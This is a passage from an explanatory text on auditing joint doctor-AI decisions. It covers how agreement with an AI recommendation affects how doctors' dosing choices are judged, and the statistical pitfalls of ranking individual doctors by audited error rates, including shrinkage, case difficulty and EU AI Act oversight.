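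| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Decisions were rated 0.42 points higher when the AI supported the dose given, whichever dose it was, and another 0.29 points higher when that dose was standard. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, these two effects nearly cancelled, which is why Tacconelli and colleagues found little difference between accepting and rejecting that advice. A group of 248 German doctors also judged rejecting standard advice less reasonable than accepting it. Doctors' judgments matter here because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

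Fear of blame could change the errors a human and an AI make together. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans because they don't dare to contradict an AI's warning. In an audit, this would show up as doctors accepting more false alarms, even when their first judgements were right. Telling doctors how often the AI's warnings are wrong might not help, because they may already know.

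### Rating individual workers

An organisation could use an error model to rank its staff, but one person's records usually contain too few errors for a reliable ranking. Suppose 20 equally good doctors each have 200 audited cases and a true error rate of 5%. Each would average ten errors, but by chance the unluckiest would typically have about 16 and the luckiest about five. A manager might wrongly conclude that one doctor is three times as careful as another.

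Adjusting for chance shrinks the apparent differences between doctors' error rates. If doctors' true error rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best estimate for a doctor with 16 errors in 200 cases is 5.9%, not 8%. The model also has to adjust for harder cases and for the AI version each doctor used, or it will attribute the effects of patients and software to the doctors.

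Rating doctors can also distort the data, because they might avoid difficult patients or look at the AI's output before entering their "first" judgement. To protect the audit, an organisation could keep names out of routine analyses and have a colleague review a doctor's cases before drawing any conclusion from an unusual error rate.

In the EU, software that evaluates employees' performance may count as a high-risk AI system. An error model used to evaluate employees could then also need human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act.
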